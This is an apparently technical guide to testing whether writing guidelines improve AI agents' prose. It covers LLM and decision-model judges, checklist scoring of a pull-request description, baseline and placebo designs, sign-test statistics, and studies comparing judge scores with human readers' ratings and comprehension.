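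### Cheaper judges and shared mistakes

Decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, can also apply a checklist. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with the three LLM judges on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a text and a criterion. They made 27 comparisons for each decision model. When the LLMs judged one criterion at a time, Jev was significantly less accurate in four comparisons and more accurate in four, and the Decider was less accurate in five and more accurate in eight. Judging all the pairs cost about six cents with Jev and between 29 and 325 times as much with the LLM judges.

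A decision model can't explain its verdict, so an author learns only which criterion failed. It's also a poor check on an LLM judge, because both make the same mistakes. When Jev was confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

Some of these shared errors concern writing quality. On essays by learners of English, human raters gave 36% of their scores at levels 4 and 5, while Jev and the LLM judges each gave at most 4%. Raising the reasoning effort to high changed each LLM judge's overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. If two judges agree that a summary fails a criterion, that is weak confirmation, and the criterion's wording may have misled them both.

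### The pull-request description, scored

This checklist covers the two versions of the pull-request description about wrong dates. The intended reader of the description is a reviewer who programs but did not follow the agent's work. The verdicts come from checking each version by hand, not from an LLM judge.

| | Criterion | Draft | Rewrite | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first sentence says what the change does. | No | Yes | The draft opens with the old fault |
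| 2 | The text states the cause of the fault. | Yes | Yes | Both say how the code read times without an offset |
| 3 | Each part of the program has one name. A shortened form of the same name is allowed. | No | Yes | The draft has "normalization step", "check" and "validator" |
| 4 | The text says which records can still show wrong dates. | Yes | Yes | Both name imports from before March |
| 5 | If the text proposes more work, it says whether the agent has done it. | No | Yes | "A backfill should fix that" doesn't say |
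| 6 | The text explains every specialist term, except those a working programmer would know. | Yes | Yes | Programmers know "backfill" and "UTC offset" |
| 7 | The text says what the agent tested and where. | Yes | Yes | Both mention new tests and a local run |
| 8 | No sentence has more than 25 words. | No | No | The longest have 27 and 29 words |

The draft meets four of the eight criteria and scores 0.50. The rewrite meets seven and scores 0.88. It fails the last criterion because its longest sentence is longer than the draft's, which is easy to miss but which a program can check. Splitting that sentence after "one day too early" fixes the problem.

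The score depends on the reader. If the reader is a sales manager, the exception for programmers in criterion 6 doesn't apply, and both versions fail the criterion because neither explains "UTC offset". Their scores drop to 0.38 and 0.75.

The score also depends on the weights. Criteria 2, 4, 5 and 7 check for facts. If these have weight 3 and the others weight 1, the draft scores 10/16, or 0.63, and the rewrite 15/16, or 0.94. The gap is smaller than with equal weights because the draft already contained most of the facts.

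The rewrite dropped the fact that the check is "deliberately conservative", but the checklist has no criterion for that fact. If a ninth criterion covered it and all nine had equal weight, the draft would score 5/9 (0.56) and the rewrite 7/9 (0.78). A checklist for comparing a text with its rewrite therefore needs a criterion for every fact that the reader would miss if it were dropped.

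## How can one test whether a guideline improves an agent's writing?

The basic test is to give an agent the same tasks with and without the guideline and compare what it writes. The rewritten pull-request description scored 0.88 and the draft 0.50, but this is weak evidence of how the guideline affects an agent's writing, because it comes from one text and the rewrite needed a fact that the draft didn't contain. In a proper test, the agent writes both versions itself, many times. Most of the effort goes into ensuring that only the guideline differs between the two sets of runs and that the score measures something readers need.

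### Choosing the tasks

The best test tasks are ones the agent receives in real use, such as old bug reports from the project. They should call for different kinds of text, because a result on a single task mainly reflects how well the skill suits that task (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026, *SkillEval*). *A Proposed Framework For Evaluating Skills* (Shaposhnikov, 2026) found that one test task covered 28% of a skill's instructions on average, and five covered 78%. Shaposhnikov works at Tessl, which sells tools for testing skills.

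The test request must not reveal the guideline. If it asks for "a short summary in plain words", the baseline agent, which runs without the guideline, already has half of it. When Shaposhnikov had an agent generate tasks from skills, 30% of the tasks revealed a good part of the scoring criteria, despite instructions to avoid this. The difference between agents with and without the skill was smaller on those tasks.

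The test should include a few tasks where the guideline doesn't apply. NVIDIA's testing tool SkillEvaluator can generate such tasks to check whether the agent avoids opening the skill when it isn't needed. For a writing skill, one could ask the agent to quote an error message exactly, since rewording the message to make it clearer would make the quotation inaccurate.

### Running the agent with and without the guideline

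The testing guide on the Agent Skills website recommends running each task once with the skill and once without it as a baseline, each time in a clean context. Otherwise the agent in the baseline run might still see the guideline or imitate text it wrote under it. Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing and testing other skills, starts a separate agent for every run, according to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*. If the guideline is in a context file, the tester has to remove it from the project for the baseline runs.

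Both sets of runs should happen at the same time, because baseline texts saved from an earlier test may come from a different version of the model. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) simulated a skill that did nothing and compared it with a stored baseline from a slightly weaker version of the model. The useless skill passed each statistical test in the paper at least 65% of the time, and passed one of them 99% of the time.

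The tester should also use the agent that people will work with. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested the same skills with nine combinations of model and agent software. On 37% of the 87 tasks, the skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

An agent writes a different text each time, so each task needs several runs. Anthropic's *Skill Creator* page suggests asking for ten runs of a skill to see how much the results vary. Han and colleagues used three runs per condition. Many published results come from fewer runs. In NVIDIA's August 2026 figures for more than 300 of its own skills, 85% had one attempt per task, and the company gives no confidence intervals.

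If the guideline is in a skill, the tester has to decide whether to tell the agent to use it. In Shaposhnikov's runs, Claude Code opened the skill 98% of the time when told to and 41% when not. A test of the guideline's text should include that instruction, and a test of what users will get should leave it out. Promptfoo, another testing tool, can check whether the agent opened the skill. In a test of what users will get, runs in which it didn't should still count. An agent may open a writing skill mainly for long, difficult texts, so a tester who dropped the other runs would be comparing difficult texts with ordinary ones.

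Two full runs also differ in the work itself. If the agent finds the cause of the wrong dates in one run and misses it in the other, the two summaries describe different events, and the better work may produce the clearer summary. To isolate the writing, the tester can stop a session just before the final message, copy it, and have the agent write that message once with the guideline and once without. This also takes less computation, because the agent does the work only once. Some full runs are still needed to test whether the guideline harms the work and whether the agent still follows it after two hours of coding.

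### Placebo text

A guideline adds text to the agent's context, and extra text can affect an agent regardless of content. To separate this effect from that of the guideline's content, some researchers also test a placebo, which is other text of about the same length.

*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this design in July 2026 to test skills from a library of 216,938. The tasks were mostly small programming and data-processing problems, and a program marked the answers right or wrong. Each model tried the tasks with no skill, with three skills found by a keyword search of the library's titles, and with three irrelevant skills of similar length. Each task in a second set of 260 depended on invented rules, such as an unusual way to compute a checksum, that only one skill explained. Each model also tried these tasks with that skill. The table shows the share of tasks each model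 solved.

| Model | Ordinary tasks, no skill | Retrieved skills | Irrelevant skills | Invented rules, no skill | The right skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 83% | 84% | 0% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 92% | 93% | 0% | 99% |

Retrieved skills never beat the placebo, which was irrelevant text. The placebo hurt Haiku 4.5 nearly as much as the retrieved skills did, so without it one might have blamed the damage on bad advice in the skills. The right skill helped a lot when the model could not have known the answer. Sha and colleagues got a similar result with 18 questions about details in real skills from the library, such as a reagent's dose. No model answered any of them without the right skill, and with it the models answered between 61% and 78%.

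If writing works the same way, a guideline should help most when it supplies information the model doesn't have, such as who reads the project's reports or what the team calls each component. Current models can already write in the active voice, but they may not do so by default. Anthropic distinguishes skills that add an ability from skills that encode a preference, which make the model do steps it can already do in the way the team wants. A plain-language guideline mostly encodes preferences, and SkillCenter's tasks, which have right or wrong answers, provide little evidence about those. The models in that study also answered in one step instead of working as agents.

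Chettupalli and Dingari tested three published writing skills in this way in November 2026, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The skills covered Associated Press (AP) news style, APA references, and commit messages. A program checked whether each text followed the rules. All three skills helped both models. With the APA skill, for example, Haiku passed 71 of 72 tasks, compared with 61 without it.

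The placebo for the AP skill helped too, although it contained general advice on news writing and none of the rules that the program checked. Haiku passed 9 of 44 tasks with it and 1 without it. Chettupalli and Dingari think it prompted the models to use conventions they had already learned. The real skill helped much more, with 11 passes in 13 tasks compared with 1 without it.

The placebo can be irrelevant text, which shows the effect of the extra length, or a related sentence such as "Write clearly for a reviewer who has not seen this work", which shows how much a reminder to write well helps. If a 5,000-token guideline doesn't improve the agent's writing more than that sentence does, the team should use the sentence.

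Another control keeps the skill's name but replaces its contents. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) tested this on logic and mathematics problems and found that it eliminated the largest gains. Renaming a skill while keeping its contents changed little.

### Hiding which text is which

A judge that is told which text was written with the guideline may favour that text, so skill-creator includes a blind comparison. The judge gets two outputs labelled A and B and isn't told which skill produced each one, or whether one came from an agent without a skill. According to Anthropic's *Blind Comparator Agent*, the file with the judge's instructions, the judge writes its own criteria for content and structure, scores both outputs from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and then picks a winner.

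Three of these instructions don't suit a test of writing. Anthropic tells the judge not to favour outputs because of style preferences, which makes sense for a skill that fills in PDF forms, but a writing test is meant to measure style. Anthropic also wants ties to be rare, so the judge has to choose between two commit messages that may be equally clear. Finally, the judge invents criteria for each task, so it may apply a different standard every time. A judge of writing needs a fixed checklist, a description of the reader, and permission to call a tie.

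The order of the texts can also sway a judge. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) had its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score every pair in both orders and then pooled the scores. If the judge only picks a winner, a simple rule is to count a win when the same text wins in both orders and a tie otherwise.

File names can also reveal which text was written with the guideline. The Agent Skills guide uses folders called "with_skill" and "without_skill" for outputs, so the tester should copy the texts to files with neutral names before the judge sees them. The tester should also remove sentences like "I followed the style guide". Even then, a judge may recognise a text in Simplified Technical English by its style.

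### Criteria that repeat the guideline

A test can show a large improvement just because its criteria repeat the guideline's rules. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, shows this most clearly. The researchers, all at Tessl, built about 1,000 tasks from 500 published skills and ran them on 19 combinations of model and agent software in June 2026.

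The procedure is mostly automatic. One agent works out what software and files a skill needs. Another writes a realistic request and two hidden lists of criteria, and a third discards tasks that are broken or reveal the criteria. An agent then solves each task with and without the skill, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores both solutions.

One list covers whether the agent completed the task, and the other whether it followed the skill's instructions. Each is worth 100 points. For a skill about the command-line tool of the AI company Hugging Face, the agent had to repair an outdated script. One criterion on the first list required the new script to be in the right place, and one on the second required the script never to use the tool's old name.

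| Model | Instructions followed, without and with the skill | Task completed, without and with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.8 → 88.0 | 93.3 → 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 → 85.9 | 89.8 → 97.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6 → 75.3 | 85.3 → 93.0 |

Most of the gain is in following instructions. Shaposhnikov and colleagues call such a gain "expected by construction", because an agent without the skill can meet the instruction-following criteria only if it happens to make the same choices. They also warn that a single judge may be biased, particularly on style criteria.

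Similarly, if a writing guideline limits sentences to 20 words and the checklist tests for the same limit, a higher score shows only that the agent followed the guideline.

Criteria that test whether the agent follows the guideline are still useful, but they belong on a separate list from the criteria for clarity. If the agent breaks the rules as often with the guideline as without it, a difference in clarity probably has another cause. If it follows the rules and the texts are no clearer, the problem is in the rules. Someone should write the clarity criteria from what the reader needs, ideally before reading the guideline. One such criterion is "The text says which records can still show wrong dates."

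### A test of the Strunk skill

Tessl also publishes tests of individual skills, including a copy of *Writing Clearly and Concisely*, the skill with Strunk's rules that obra and softaworks publish in different versions. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did three tasks with and without the skill: rewriting an onboarding guide, writing a README (a project's introductory page), and improving a program's error messages. Each task had 12 criteria, scored from 0% to 100%.

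The average with the skill was 94%, which Tessl reports as 1.02 times the baseline. Another version, which splits the book into several files as softaworks does, averaged 96%, or 1.01 times its baseline.

In the first test, 30 of the 36 criteria were already at 100% without the skill. With it, three criteria rose, three fell and 30 did not change:

| Task | Criterion | Without the skill | With the skill |
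|---|---|---|---|
| README | Parallel list items | 75% | 100% |
| Error messages | Omit needless words, second message | 0% | 100% |
| Error messages | Positive form throughout | 66% | 77% |
| README | Topic sentence for the section on alternatives | 37% | 0% |
| Error messages | Specific cause, first message | 100% | 62% |
| Error messages | Concrete state, sixth message | 100% | 87% |

The test has a ceiling effect. If all criteria count equally, the baseline averages 92.4%, so even a perfect skill could have added only 7.6 points. The actual gain was 1.3 points, and the average would have fallen without the criterion about needless words in one error message.

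When a model passes a test without the skill, Anthropic takes this as a sign that the skill may no longer be needed. That may be true here, but the tasks could also be too easy. Good prose is the stated goal of all three, so the agent is already concentrating on the writing. The hard-to-read messages that Clark and colleagues collected came at the end of coding turns, when the agent had been concentrating on the code.

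Most of the criteria also restate Strunk's rules, such as "Active voice throughout" and "No expletive openings" (sentences that begin with "there is" or "it is"). They measure whether the writing follows the rules, which Sonnet 4.6 evidently does without being told. Two of the three scores that fell were on the few criteria about content. An error message that gives its cause less precisely is worse for the user, even if it is short. But these are single scores from one small test, and another run might reverse them. Tessl is also a vendor that wants people to use its tests, although this result does not favor the skill.

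The tester can first run the baseline on a few spare tasks to find any criteria that every text passes. Such criteria can't show an improvement, so the tester needs to make them stricter or use harder tasks, but can leave a criterion unchanged if failing it would be serious. The tester has to make these changes before seeing any text written with the guideline. Otherwise it is easy to keep the criteria that happen to favour the guideline.

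### Counting the pairs that changed

For a small test, the simplest statistic is the sign test. For each task, the tester records whether the text written with the guideline scored higher or lower than the baseline text, and ignores ties. If the guideline made no difference, each remaining pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With n changed pairs, of which k went in the less common direction, the two-sided p-value is

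p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of n. The p-value can't exceed 1. It is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the guideline does nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

A test in which fewer than six pairs change can't reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05. If five pairs change and all five improve, p = 2/32 = 0.0625, while six out of six gives p = 2/64 = 0.031. If the guideline wins on 13 of 20 tasks, loses on 4 and ties on 3, p = 0.049, which just passes. For results that are either right or wrong, this calculation is called the exact McNemar test, which Sha and colleagues used for their skills.

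The pairs must be independent, so the unit has to be the task, not the criterion. Tessl's 36 criteria can't be treated as 36 coin tosses, because one vague error message can fail the criteria on specific language, concrete state and cause. The test had three tasks, of which one score stayed the same, one fell by a point and one rose by five. Even if all three had improved, p would have been 0.25.

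Repeated runs of one task aren't independent, because they share its difficulty. The tester should average them first, so that each task contributes one difference. In an extreme example from Chettupalli and Dingari, one coin toss decides every difference in a test, so a useless skill passes half the time, however many differences there are.

Small tests also miss real improvements. The table covers the case where a guideline wins three of every four pairs, which is a large effect, and no pairs tie.

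| Tasks | Wins needed for p below 0.05 | Chance of getting that many |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 15 | 62% |
| 40 | 27 | 90% |

With 12 tasks, a test will probably find "no significant difference" even for a good guideline. Detecting smaller effects takes far more tasks. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations of pass-or-fail tasks, a conventional test needed 137 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 10 percentage points in the pass rate. The sign test also ignores the size of each change, so the report should give the average uplift as well.

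The tester has to fix the number of tasks in advance. If someone recalculates the p-value after every new result and stops as soon as it looks good, a useless guideline has many opportunities to pass by chance. In the same simulations, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% passed up to 34.5% of useless skills when the p-value was recalculated this way. Editing the guideline and testing it again causes the same problem. Even with a method that corrects for repeated checking within one test, a useless skill submitted 20 times passed at least once in 42% of simulations. A team can use one set of tasks to improve its guideline, but it needs new tasks for the final test.

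### Checking for harm

A guideline can raise the clarity score and still make the agent's texts worse overall, so the test also has to check whether other qualities got worse.

**Accuracy.** Someone should check every claim in both texts against the log. The most likely new errors are guesses restated as facts. A small test can't rule out rare errors. If 20 texts from 20 tasks contain no false claims, the true share of texts with a false claim could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

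To catch omissions, the tester lists the facts each text's reader needs before seeing the texts. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, describes a skill that became cheaper and faster but less complete after a revision. Its developers noticed because they scored completeness separately, and a later version restored it.

The tester should record both total length and average sentence length, because one can rise while the other falls, as happened in the rewritten pull-request description.

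The project's own tests show whether the agent still completes its tasks when given the guideline. A writing guideline could lower task success, because in SkillCenter even irrelevant text made Haiku 4.5 solve fewer tasks.

Skill-creator's benchmark mode records time and token use as well as the pass rate, so a test can also show whether a guideline changes the cost of a task. In the June 2026 study, skills raised the average cost of a task from $2.56 to $3.94 for Claude Opus 4.7 and lowered it from $0.87 to $0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A style guideline is less likely to save money, because it doesn't help the agent find a shorter way to do the task.

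### A protocol for a small team

1. Write down who the reader is, which comparison will decide the result, and how large an uplift would justify the guideline.
2. Collect 20 tasks from real work, and a few more where the guideline shouldn't apply. Keep some spare tasks for trying out the criteria and another 20 for retesting a revised guideline.
3. List the facts each reader needs. Write about eight clarity criteria from those needs, and put the guideline's own rules on a separate list.
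4. Run the baseline on the spare tasks, and fix any criterion that every text passes or fails.
5. Run each of the 20 tasks three times with no guideline, three times with the guideline, and three times with one sentence asking for clear writing. Use clean sessions and mix the order, so that a change in the model affects all three conditions equally.
6. Record whether the agent loaded the guideline, and keep every run.
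7. Give the texts neutral names, remove any mention of the guideline, and have an LLM judge score them. A person who doesn't know which is which should score a sample too, because the judge can be wrong in ways the statistics won't reveal.
8. Average the three runs for each task. Count the tasks on which the guideline beat the baseline, apply the sign test, and report the average uplift. Then compare the guideline with the single sentence in the same way.
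9. Check accuracy, omissions, length, task success and cost. Read every text that contains a new false claim or lacks a needed fact.

That makes 180 runs. At the average costs Shaposhnikov and colleagues report for Sonnet 4.6, they would cost about $220, not counting the judging. A team that can't afford this can copy 20 finished sessions, have the agent rewrite only the final message in each, and do a few full runs to check whether the guideline causes harm.

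## Do judges' scores match what human readers think and understand?

LLM judges are better than readability formulas at predicting how easy people will say a text is to read. They are less reliable on style and usefulness, where two judges can agree with each other but disagree with experts. Human ratings also have limits, because readers can give two texts the same marks and still understand one better.

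### How easy a text seems

The simplest test of an automatic score is whether it rises and falls with people's ratings. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze ran this test in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), using 60 summaries of scientific papers, some written by experts and some by GPT-3, an early language model. People had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for reading ease.

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Flesch-Kincaid, the most used formula in research on plain-language summaries, reached 0.16. Dale-Chall, which counts unfamiliar words, was the best of the eight formulas at 0.37. The five language models did better, at 0.45 to 0.56, with Llama 3.3 70B the highest.

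Even 0.56 isn't very high, since it means the judge's scores account for only about 31% of the variation in people's ratings. It is also slightly inflated, because the researchers tried three prompts and reported the one that did best on these same summaries.

Readability formulas do badly because they count long words and long sentences. A technical term worsens the score even when the text explains it, and the explanation can worsen it further by making the sentence longer. For example, a summary about a breath test for lung disease explains "acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS)" as "a very serious lung disease". Readers gave the summary 4.05 out of 5, and all five models gave it 4 or 4.5. But the Flesch-Kincaid formula put it at college level, and the Gunning Fog formula put it above the level of a college graduate.

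Flesch-Kincaid can also rate a hard text as easier than a simple one. One medical abstract got a grade of 10, partly because it is full of short abbreviations such as "GCDC" and "SPE". A children's article about wind power got 16.5, probably because of words like "electricity". Llama 3.3 70B gave the abstract 1 out of 5 for readability and the article 4. When Cachola and colleagues ranked ten collections of summaries by readability, computer science abstracts came second by Flesch-Kincaid and last by Llama's scores.

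LLM judges also have an advantage over formulas on other texts. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 measures on five datasets, using Llama 3.3 70B as the LLM judge. When the judge sorted texts into three levels of difficulty, its rank correlation with the human labels ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. The best formula or simple count for each dataset had a correlation between 0.37 and 0.59.

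In two of the datasets, though, the label is the level the text was meant for, such as a school grade, so a high correlation there doesn't show that readers would agree with the judge. In a third, made up of GPT-4's answers to "why" questions, the harder answers tended to be longer, so the judge could do little better than a word count. The judge's scores correlated with the labels at 0.49, and the number of words at 0.46.

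### Two wordings of the same text

All the judges in those two studies were small or are now old. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They also tested whether a score can detect that one wording is easier to read than another wording of the same content, which is closer to what a guideline test measures.

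Researchers recorded the eye movements of 638 adults as they read paragraphs from a set of 162 taken from Guardian news articles. Each person read half of their paragraphs in the original wording and half in a simpler version written by language teachers. On average, about 106 people read each version of a paragraph. When a text is hard, readers look at each word for longer, skip fewer words and jump back more often.

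For every paragraph, the researchers subtracted the judge's score for the simple version from its score for the original. They did the same with the eye measurements, then checked whether the two differences were correlated. For the language models, the formulas and two commercial systems, the correlations were mostly low, and many were not statistically significant. The newer models did no better than the older ones. Changing the prompt, or asking for a score from 1 to 100 instead of a school grade, made little difference.

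Simple properties of the words did better, especially surprisal, which measures how unpredictable each word is given the words before it. The researchers computed it with Pythia 70M, a tiny model by current standards. The result fits Clark and colleagues' worry about rare word sequences like "verified red".

The formulas generally did better when the researchers correlated scores with reading measures across all the texts, without pairing the versions. This suggests that the formulas partly detect the topic. A formula can distinguish a text about kidney disease from one about a football match, but this doesn't help an author choose between two descriptions of the same bug fix.

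The experiment has limits as a test of judges. The models scored each version separately, and might have detected more differences by comparing the two side by side. The improvements were also small, averaging 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers. Finally, eye movements measure effort, and a reader could read a sentence easily but still misunderstand it.

### Style and usefulness

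Judges do worse when they have to choose the better written of two competent texts. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Correctness* with 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with errors, avoided large differences in length, and kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text. Fourteen LLM judges, all from 2025, picked the annotators' choice 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

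Most of these texts are stories, poems, advertisements and the like, and the annotators and judges looked for creativity and emotional effect. The category closest to agents' writing is functional documents, such as meeting minutes, product manuals and abstracts. In English, the judges were right on 55% to 74% of these pairs, averaging about 62%. In Chinese, they averaged only about 46%.

A small model trained to reason about preferences before choosing matched the annotators on 82% of all the English pairs, so the annotators' preferences weren't random. The general-purpose judges apparently applied a different standard.

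In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied longer texts that resemble an agent's research report. They had 105 researchers compare drafts of literature reviews on topics they knew, without telling them whether a person or an AI system wrote each draft. The language model Qwen3-235B then judged 500 of the same comparisons. The table shows how often two researchers agreed with each other, how often Qwen3-235B agreed with the judge model DeepSeek-V3.2, and how often Qwen3-235B agreed with the researchers.

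| Criterion | Two experts | Two judges | Judge and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the literature | 83% | 78% | 59% |
| Supports its claims | 56% | 75% | 55% |
| Organises the field well | 64% | 75% | 60% |
| Suggests useful research | 56% | 74% | 62% |
| Useful overall | 86% | 75% | 61% |

The last column can't reach 100% because the judge always had to pick a winner and got half a point whenever the experts called a tie or rejected both drafts. But the gap on overall usefulness is large. Experts mostly agreed on which draft they would rather start from, and the judge often chose the other one. The second judge usually made the same choice as the first, so adding it would have given false reassurance.

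The experts agreed with each other only 56% of the time on support for claims and on research suggestions, so no judge can closely match them as a group on either criterion.

In the overall rankings, the judge and the experts disagreed mostly about human writing. Experts ranked the human drafts first, while the judge ranked them eighth out of ten. The judge ranked the nine AI systems in the same order as the experts, except for two swaps between neighbours with similar scores. This is more encouraging for guideline tests, which compare one AI text with another. However, a ranking averages many comparisons, so it can be accurate even when the judge's individual verdicts aren't.

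### Agreement that isn't due to chance

Percentages like these can mislead when most texts pass a criterion. Suppose a person and a judge each check 20 summaries against the criterion "explains every specialist term". Nearly every summary passes in the first set below, but only half pass in the second.

| | Both say yes | Only the person | Only the judge | Both say no | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
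|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good summaries | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |
| Mixed summaries | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |

In the first set, the person and the judge each say yes to 90% of the summaries. If they did so at random, both would say yes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would say no 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa compares the actual agreement with this figure:

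κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the first set, kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11. The negative value makes sense, because the judge found neither of the two summaries that the person failed. In the second set, the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60, because the judge found eight of the ten summaries that the person failed.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also works for grades from 1 to 5. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with experts who had graded news summaries. The judges agreed moderately with the experts on coherence, consistency with the source and relevance, with alphas between 0.48 and 0.64. On fluency (whether the sentences are well formed), alpha was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen.

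It would be surprising if language models couldn't recognise a well-formed sentence, and details of the study give reasons to doubt that conclusion. The judges had instructions to look for formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case, so the judges may have marked every summary down. Crowd workers who graded the same summaries also agreed poorly with the experts, with an alpha of −0.39.

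Alpha is also lower when a judge is consistently stricter than the experts. If the experts gave every summary a 5 and the judge gave every one a 4, alpha would be close to −1, even though the judge ranked no pair in the wrong order. Such a judge could still measure a guideline's uplift, because the one-point difference would cancel out when the tester subtracts the baseline.

Haldar and colleagues also examined the numbers inside each model just before it gave its grade. They used some of the expert grades to train a simple classifier that predicts a grade from these numbers. On summaries the classifier hadn't seen, its alpha for fluency was 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. The numbers inside the models therefore contained information about fluency that the models' scores didn't reflect, so a judge that fails a validation test may do better with a different prompt or scale.

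### Which readers count

Different groups of readers can reach opposite verdicts, though studies of judges often treat human opinion as a single standard. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and writers with graduate training wrote short literary excerpts in the styles of 50 famous authors. A group of 28 trained writers and a group of 516 college-educated general readers then compared the excerpts without knowing who wrote them.

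The reported odds ratios imply that, when the models worked from a prompt, the trained writers chose the AI excerpt over the human one for its writing quality about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. A judge that agreed perfectly with one group would therefore often disagree with the other.

The general readers also hardly agreed with each other about writing quality (kappa 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers), so their slight preference for AI is an average of very different tastes. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on each author's books, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, at 58% and 70%. So the trained writers had disliked something about the earlier AI style and weren't simply biased against machines. A count of clichés explained part of their dislike.

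Commit messages are very different from literature, but testing a judge on either requires choosing which readers to compare it with. If a team checks its judge only against developers' labels, it learns little about how well the judge's scores match what sales managers think or understand.

Choosing readers by how they describe themselves isn't reliable either. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested people on medical summaries and found that participants who called themselves experts on a topic answered the fewest questions about it correctly.

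### What readers understood

That study's main purpose was to compare what readers think of a text with what they learn from it. Guo and colleagues randomly chose 50 abstracts from a large collection of biomedical papers. Each abstract had one plain-language summary written by a person and six written by GPT-4, each with a different prompt. Some prompts stressed one quality, such as simplicity or accuracy.

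The 150 participants lived in the United States and had no medical training. Each read summaries without knowing who wrote them and rated their simplicity and structure from 1 to 5. With the summary still on the screen, they answered three multiple-choice questions about why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found. The summary then disappeared, and participants wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they compared the summary with the original abstract and rated how complete and accurate it seemed.

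No GPT-4 version got significantly higher ratings than the human summaries on anything, and only one got significantly lower ones, for lack of background information. But participants answered significantly more of the multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries. Their recall didn't differ significantly.

All three readability formulas the researchers used wrongly rated the GPT-4 summaries as easier. The researchers also tested whether ten other automatic scores predicted correct answers. Most of these scores measured how closely a summary's words matched a reference text, or how predictable its wording was.

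Only one score, QAEval, was a statistically significant predictor of comprehension. It generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can find the answers in the summary. Two coherence scores were almost as strongly related to comprehension and narrowly missed significance, so QAEval's lead may be due to chance. Still, it makes sense that a score based on finding answers would predict whether people can find them. Checklist criteria such as "says which records can still show wrong dates" similarly check whether a text contains a particular answer.

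None of the ten was an LLM judge with a prompt, so the study doesn't show that such a judge would have missed the difference. One indirect hint that it might have comes from Llama 3.3 70B, the best judge in the study by Cachola and colleagues. It gave human summaries from the same collection an average of only 2.23 out of 5, not far above its scores for abstracts aimed at experts. Readers understood summaries of this kind better than GPT-4's, but Llama didn't score the GPT-4 versions and might have given them low scores too.

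Among the more careful responses, participants who rated a summary higher also tended to answer more questions correctly. But their ratings didn't show which kind of summary worked better.

Two other studies found that people understood AI summaries better than human ones. In *From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024), 250 people read short statements about papers in the journal PNAS, some written by the papers' authors and some by GPT-4. After each statement, they answered one multiple-choice question and summarised the research in their own words. They did better after reading GPT-4's statements and also rated them as clearer.

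In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they first asked a chatbot at least three questions, and GPT-5.2 then wrote each reader a summary based on their conversation. The average comprehension score rose from 9.03 in the first part to 9.83 in the second; 27 people did better in the second part and 13 did worse.

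| | Guo and colleagues | Markowitz | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text | GPT-4, six prompts | GPT-4, one prompt | GPT-5.2, after a chat with the reader |
| Human text | Plain-language summaries from biomedical journals | Statements for scientists in other fields | Experts' plain-language summaries |
| Choice of texts | Random | The pairs that differed most in common words | Reviews on major causes of death |
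| Questions | Three, multiple choice | One, multiple choice, and a free summary | Several, with more than one right answer possible |
| Better understood | Human | AI | AI |

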